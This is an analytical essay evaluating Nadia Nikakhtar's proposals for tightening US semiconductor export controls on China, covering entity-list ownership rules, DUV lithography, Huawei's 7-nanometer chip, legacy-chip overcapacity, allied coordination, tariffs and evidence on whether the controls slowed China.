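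The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The license requirement lets officials examine such a buyer and stop the sale before the chips leave.

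The rule partly does what Nikakhtar wanted in third countries, but officials will review data center applications case by case, while she would have them start from a presumption of denial. BIS closed the incorporation gap in about a year, but renting remained outside the controls for four years. CSIS's observation that governments fix loopholes as they find them therefore describes the incorporation gap better than it describes renting.

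### Refusals, inspections and foreign-made goods

Nikakhtar wanted several other measures to make the ownership test effective. The most important was a presumption of denial, which would also apply to every company on the Entity List. She pointed out that officials reviewed applications for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC case by case. AVIC, a listed state-owned maker of military aircraft, even had a presumption of approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said in a press release that listed companies "generally" face a presumption of denial. Both statements can be true, because according to her testimony, hundreds of the roughly 2,400 listed organizations were under case-by-case review.

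She supported the demand with licensing statistics that are accurate but weaker evidence than she suggested. BIS denied 281 of 35,346 applications worldwide in 2018, or 0.8 percent, and 707 of 41,446 in 2021, or 1.7 percent, so the number of denials grew to about two and a half times its 2018 level in three years. The worldwide rate is also of limited use for judging licensing to China, because the largest group of approvals each year, around 5,000 licenses, was for military aircraft and related items, which the US arms embargo keeps from China.

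Nikakhtar said that BIS approved "well over 90%" of licenses for China itself. Her testimony includes no table of Chinese applications to support this, and Coonen's figure for 2022 is only 91 percent. Nikakhtar also said that officials sometimes return an application to avoid a dispute between departments, after which some exporters ship the goods and others don't. If so, no approval rate calculated from these figures can show how much BIS let through.

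Nikakhtar argued for refusing licenses until China allows free inspections. She noted that the Chinese commerce ministry lets other U.S. Commerce Department officials carry out full audits in antidumping cases, and concluded that it restricts BIS to hide violations. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that a Chinese exporter that refuses an antidumping audit can expect a higher duty, while China has faced few consequences for obstructing BIS. Nikakhtar's condition would create a similar penalty, which is a good reason to try it. But Beijing might prefer to go without the goods, as its limits on H20 and H200 imports suggest.

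She also wanted US rules to cover more goods made abroad. As she described the foreign direct product rule, it applied only if both the American technology and the resulting product fell within narrow categories. She would have required a license to ship a product to China whenever the technology was controlled for any of a broad range of reasons and the product would need a license if it came from the United States. A related rule covers foreign products in which controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of the value. She wanted a lower limit for China but did not name one. Foreign manufacturers could respond to either change by removing American parts, as the chip industry had warned.

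Finally, she wanted controls on a chip to continue to apply once it is built into a finished product, as they do for military goods. Her example was a gaming computer containing "highly-sensitive semiconductors," which she said could go to China without a license if the computer itself was not on the control list. This was already out of date for the most powerful chips, because the 2022 rule had added an entry for computers containing chips above its limits, and the 2023 rules included other products containing them. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the headquarters test also applies to these computers and products. Her example remains valid for sensitive chips when the control list has no matching entry for the finished product.

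### Whether BIS and exporters could apply her test

Nikakhtar conceded that BIS lacks the resources to find every affiliate, so she gave much of the work to exporters. This makes some sense, because American exporters are subject to American courts, know their customers, and risk penalties if they don't check them. BIS would have to trace ownership in China, where it can hardly inspect anything.

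The burden on exporters would be heavy, though. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* called the duty to investigate ownership "eye-popping" even at 50 percent. At 5 percent, an exporter would have to find small stakes held through several layers of companies. The test of facts is even harder to apply, because a supplier can have a close business relationship with Huawei without helping it evade anything. Since a listing also covers EAR99 goods, a mistake about a minor shareholder could make an ordinary sale illegal.

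Nikakhtar argues that Chinese law compels companies to evade American controls. If so, a Chinese buyer's written certification that it has no ties to a listed company is worth very little. The exporter's only safe choice would be to drop the sale, so in practice the test would ban sales to many more companies than those with proven ties.

Nikakhtar's presumption of denial would reduce BIS's workload somewhat, because refusing an application takes less work than assessing it. But full inspections, if China ever agreed to them, would require many more officers. She also wanted to let the public and other agencies nominate companies for the Entity List, with deadlines for decisions. Nominations would give BIS information it doesn't have, but also more cases to examine.

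More staff would help most with violations of existing rules. An intermediary that secretly passes restricted chips to a Chinese buyer breaks the law whether the rule is narrow or broad. Chinese subsidiaries' purchases after May 2025 also broke existing rules, if BIS is right that the headquarters test never lapsed. But enforcement could not have stopped companies from using foreign subsidiaries before November 2023 or from renting chips legally before the 2026 rule. In those cases Nikakhtar's diagnosis was right, and the government had to change the text of the rules.

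## Chipmaking tools and older chips

The other two gaps Nikakhtar listed are that a Chinese plant making older chips can buy machines and employ Americans. She argued that both also help China make newer chips.

Under the 2022 rule, a plant making 28-nanometer chips could freely buy most of the machines that a plant making chips at 14/16 nanometers or below could not. Nikakhtar pointed out that most machines can serve both kinds of plant. The control therefore depends on what the buyer says it will make and whether it keeps its word.

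Lithography is the clearest example. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine shines light onto the wafer through a thin layer of water. Plants use it for 28-nanometer chips, but they can also make 7-nanometer chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of these machines. Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that the Dutch government still let certain Chinese firms buy one model, the NXT:1980i, for older chips. He said the firms then stockpiled the machines or moved them to more advanced lines. He gave no figures for how often this happened, but he described the same weakness that Nikakhtar had pointed out two years earlier.

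### Huawei's 7-nanometer chip

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor. The research firm TechInsights took the chip apart and found signs that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made it, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. SMIC was using a much more advanced process than the 2022 rule was supposed to allow.

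That November, Nikakhtar attributed the breakthrough to China's importing ASML's DUV machines "really without restrictions" and hiring engineers from the Netherlands and Taiwan, Export Compliance Daily reported. The Netherlands began requiring licenses for the most advanced DUV machines only in 2023.

Her account suggests that timing mattered at least as much as the node limit. A stricter American limit would not have been enough by itself, because the machines were Dutch. BIS would also have needed Dutch cooperation or a foreign direct product rule that covered them. Nikakhtar had asked for a broader version of that rule, so her full program might have worked.

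SMIC may also have broken the existing rules. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, answered "Potentially, yes" when asked at a House hearing in March 2024 whether the chip violated US export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Deputy Commerce Secretary Warns SMIC May Violate Regulations*.

Opinions differed on how much the chip proved. The Strategist's *Huawei’s new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* called the 14-nanometer limit one of the controls' "more overt failures." Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make 7-nanometer chips at scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*, Kendler told Congress that the chip performed worse than what Huawei had years before. Huawei's 2020 phone processor, made on a 5-nanometer line at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was indeed faster. The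 node limit had failed to hold SMIC at 14 nanometers, but Huawei was still worse off than when it could buy from TSMC.

### American staff and exempted plants

Nikakhtar objected to letting Americans work on older chips in Chinese plants. Her objection is plausible, because plants making older and newer chips use many of the same steps and all have to reduce defects, so know-how can carry over to newer chips. But she gave no example, and a rule on US persons does not cover the Dutch and Taiwanese engineers she mentioned in November.

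She also criticized the government for exempting some chipmakers from the 2022 rule for at least a year, which she said encouraged exports of leading-edge technology to China. The best-known exemptions went to Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean companies with large memory plants in China. Equipment for those plants does not go directly to SMIC or Huawei. The exemptions would help Chinese chipmakers only if machines or know-how reached them from those plants, and she cited no case of that.

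### The argument about legacy chips

Nikakhtar bases her case for controlling older chips on Chinese overproduction. She says the Chinese government has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on plants for chips at 22 nanometers and above, and that these plants already produce too much. When the surplus reaches world markets, she argues, prices will fall and manufacturers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea will lose sales. Because those sales pay for research on new nodes, she expects the manufacturers to fall behind in those nodes too.

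Weeks after the 2023 rules appeared, Nikakhtar said at the Wilson Center that the United States was "so late" in controlling mature chips. She said that 28-nanometer chips "are the ones that matter" and that smaller nodes bring "very little gains." She also said that about 99.5 percent of the Pentagon's critical capabilities depend on legacy chips, according to the Wilson Center's *Looking Deeper*.

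Nikakhtar's argument is weakest where it links legacy chip sales to new research. She testified that legacy chips bring in about 95 percent of the industry's manufacturing revenue, but cited no source. The figure can't be right for TSMC, which she named as a company that funds its newest chips with sales of older ones. TSMC reported that 7-nanometer and newer nodes brought in 53 percent of its wafer revenue in 2022. The legacy share may be closer to 95 percent when measured in chips instead of dollars, since many legacy chips cost only cents.

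TSMC can therefore pay for much of its research with revenue from fairly new nodes. Companies that make only older chips would suffer far more from a price collapse, but they do not develop the newest technology. Cheap Chinese chips could ruin them without ending the lead that the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips.

China's share of older-chip capacity is growing, though the known forecasts are less dramatic than her warnings. The market research firm TrendForce predicted in October 2023 that China's share of capacity at 28 nanometers and above would rise from 29 percent that year to 33 percent in 2027. SMIC, which makes mostly older chips, earned a record $3.19 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an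 article in China's state-run Global Times, that 90.8 percent of the revenue came from China. SMIC has so far mainly replaced imports, although many of its chips presumably leave the country inside finished products. One good quarter during an AI boom is also weak evidence of what will happen when demand falls.

Ball makes a stronger case for worrying about legacy chips than the argument based on revenue. Shortages of these cheap parts held up production of cars and appliances during the pandemic, and a country that controlled much of the supply could cause such delays deliberately, as China has with rare earths. This danger exists whether or not legacy sales pay for new research. Nikakhtar made a similar argument about Chinese supply chains in 2022.

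### What her remedy would do

Nikakhtar wanted license requirements for mature chips. In her testimony she also asked the government to restrict the "capabilities" behind China's overcapacity, which would include chipmaking tools. If the license requirements led American companies to sell fewer mature chips to China, Chinese customers would buy more from the Chinese plants that worry her. Only the restriction on tools would make it harder to build more of those plants.

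In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) proposed country-wide limits on any tool capable of advanced production. Exporters would no longer have to know what a plant makes, which would solve the problem of machines that serve both old and new nodes. The limits would also slow the expansion of legacy capacity wherever plants depend on such machines. But plants can make many of the oldest chips with simpler equipment, and Nikakhtar's remedy would have to cover that equipment too.

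### Acting before the allies

Nikakhtar thinks that waiting for allies to agree delays controls the United States needs. She cites Huawei as a precedent. When BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019, American businesses warned that foreign rivals would take their sales. She told the Senate in 2022 that allies instead quietly pulled back because the United States had given them "top cover," and that Huawei's smartphone business collapsed. She said the allies had no legal obligation to pull back.

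That leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which BIS extended in 2020 to chips made for Huawei, so TSMC and others that used American technology did have a legal obligation. Nikakhtar makes better use of the precedent in her 2023 testimony, where she cites this "broad Huawei FDPR" as a model for wider controls, because it shows that the United States can force foreign companies to comply when they can't easily do without its technology.

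The United States did act first on chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, after negotiations, so Nikakhtar's prediction that allies would follow was broadly right. But McGuire says that neither country fully matches US controls on advanced Chinese plants, which can still get allied tools, parts and servicing. Estevez, who helped negotiate the arrangements, told The Wire China in 2026 that they came "close to parity." He said that the allies had agreed to control major repairs, and that he cared less about routine servicing, which the Chinese could do themselves.

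BIS put new restrictions on some foreign-made equipment in December 2024, as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) notes. But BIS exempted key allies from its extraterritorial controls. McGuire wants to suspend those exemptions until the allies' rules match U.S. rules.

Congress is considering something similar in the MATCH Act. The bill would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the Dutch parliament wrote to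 Congress in early December 2026 to oppose the bill, arguing that it could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect.

Estevez dislikes the bill because a blanket rule would take away his successors' room to negotiate. But he also recalled that some countries preferred the United States to use the foreign direct product rule, because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales. This is much like the "top cover" Nikakhtar described. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that such cover has limits when a country's most important technology company is at stake.

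### The industry's objections

The chip industry has long argued that it needs Chinese sales to pay for research. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the U.S. government to avoid tougher controls on what it called the world's largest commercial market for commodity chips, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul* reported. Nikakhtar would not rely on "running faster" alone. She would also "block" technology transfers, while investing more at home and selling more to allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) recommended much the same approach in a report on BIS. Estevez adds that Chinese sales don't last, because China learns a technology and then undercuts the foreign companies that sold it.

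Nikakhtar's reply to toolmakers fits poorly with her argument about legacy chips. She argues that companies that lose their legacy-chip business can't afford new research, but when toolmakers say the same about losing their Chinese business, she tells them to find other customers. She could answer that a global price collapse hurts sales everywhere, while an export control closes only one market. Even so, she concedes that replacing the revenue would take time.

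A second objection is that companies will move abroad. She replies that Europe has an energy crisis, the Indo-Pacific is unstable and other regions lack skilled workers. Moving also would not fully free companies from US controls, which can apply to American technology and American staff in other countries.

Nikakhtar's answer to the warning that foreign suppliers will drop American parts and take over sales to China is weaker. She says these suppliers may be unwilling to sell there or may have worse products. That holds for immersion lithography, where ASML has almost no competition, but not for many tools that etch wafers or deposit material on them. Ball points out that Japan's Tokyo Electron is allowed to sell Chinese firms machines that do the same job as those the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are barred from selling them. He says foreign competitors' sales to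 China jumped after the US controls, so American firms lost revenue while China still got its tools. This is strong evidence against the United States acting alone for long, at least where good substitutes exist.

The last objection is that controls push China to build its own tools. Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative* raises this possibility and cites Chinese progress well past the 14/16-nanometer threshold. CSIS says that in March 2023, five months after the first rule, Beijing reportedly gave Huawei, SMIC and two Chinese toolmakers central roles in a new effort at self-reliance. But Nikakhtar said China had been trying to make mature chips independently for "at least a couple of decades," and Estevez also thinks China would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls.

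Selling tools doesn't prevent copying either. Nikakhtar told the Senate that China could reverse engineer ASML's most advanced machine within three years of getting one, though ASML took 20 years to develop it. She offered no evidence for that estimate, and McGuire considers chipmaking tools unusually hard for China to reproduce. Ball identifies a more practical problem: American and allied firms may still sell China many of the components it needs to build its own machines.

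### Tariffs

If the main worry is that cheap chips will drive out other producers, a tariff is a more direct remedy than an export control. In December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China's effort to dominate legacy chips was unreasonable and harmed US commerce. But it set the resulting tariff at zero until June 2027, while an existing 50 percent duty on Chinese chips stayed in place.

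Two other measures could affect these chips. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens US commerce and proposed action against them. Lutnick has announced a broad semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

A tariff on chips misses those that arrive inside cars, phones and appliances, unless the government also taxes the chips in finished goods. It does not protect American or Taiwanese companies from Chinese competition in other countries either. Restricting chipmaking tools could limit Chinese output for all markets, but only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperate. The United States can impose tariffs without their agreement, so combining the two policies could be useful.

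### Whether the controls slowed China

In May 2023 Nikakhtar called the 2022 rule too weak to "materially slow" China's progress in designing and making leading-edge chips. SMIC's 7-nanometer chip soon seemed to prove her right. SMIC has kept improving its process, and the processor in a newer Huawei phone has denser circuits. But Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still describes the process as 7-nanometer-class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

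Making enough of these chips is the bigger difficulty. Chinese AI chip designers are competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometer-class capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this as a more immediate constraint than design skill. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in January 2026 that "the main bottleneck is production capacity," including the advanced equipment China needs, according to congressional testimony published by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. These limits are very hard to reconcile with Nikakhtar's 2023 claim that China was already ahead of the United States at 10 nanometers and below.

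The research group Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power would shrink from roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 to 100 to 1 in 2028. McGuire similarly estimates that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

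China can still build large data centers with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales would let China import about 11 times that much computing power in a year.

Estevez concludes that the controls worked. He says they were meant to slow China down, and that China can't make comparable chips partly because it lacks the equipment. He is defending his own policy, but the production figures support him. He expects the effect to fade as China finds ways around the controls.

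It is harder to say how much of the slowdown the 2022 rule caused. The Dutch controls of 2023 and BIS's later revisions closed some of the gaps that Nikakhtar had criticized, so China faced the original rule alone only briefly. An older measure may have mattered more. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales to China of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Ball reports a widespread belief that this block, which depended on an ally's consent, is the most important obstacle to leading-edge production in China. It is much closer to the controls Nikakhtar wanted than the node limit is, because it applies to the whole country regardless of what the buyer says it will make.
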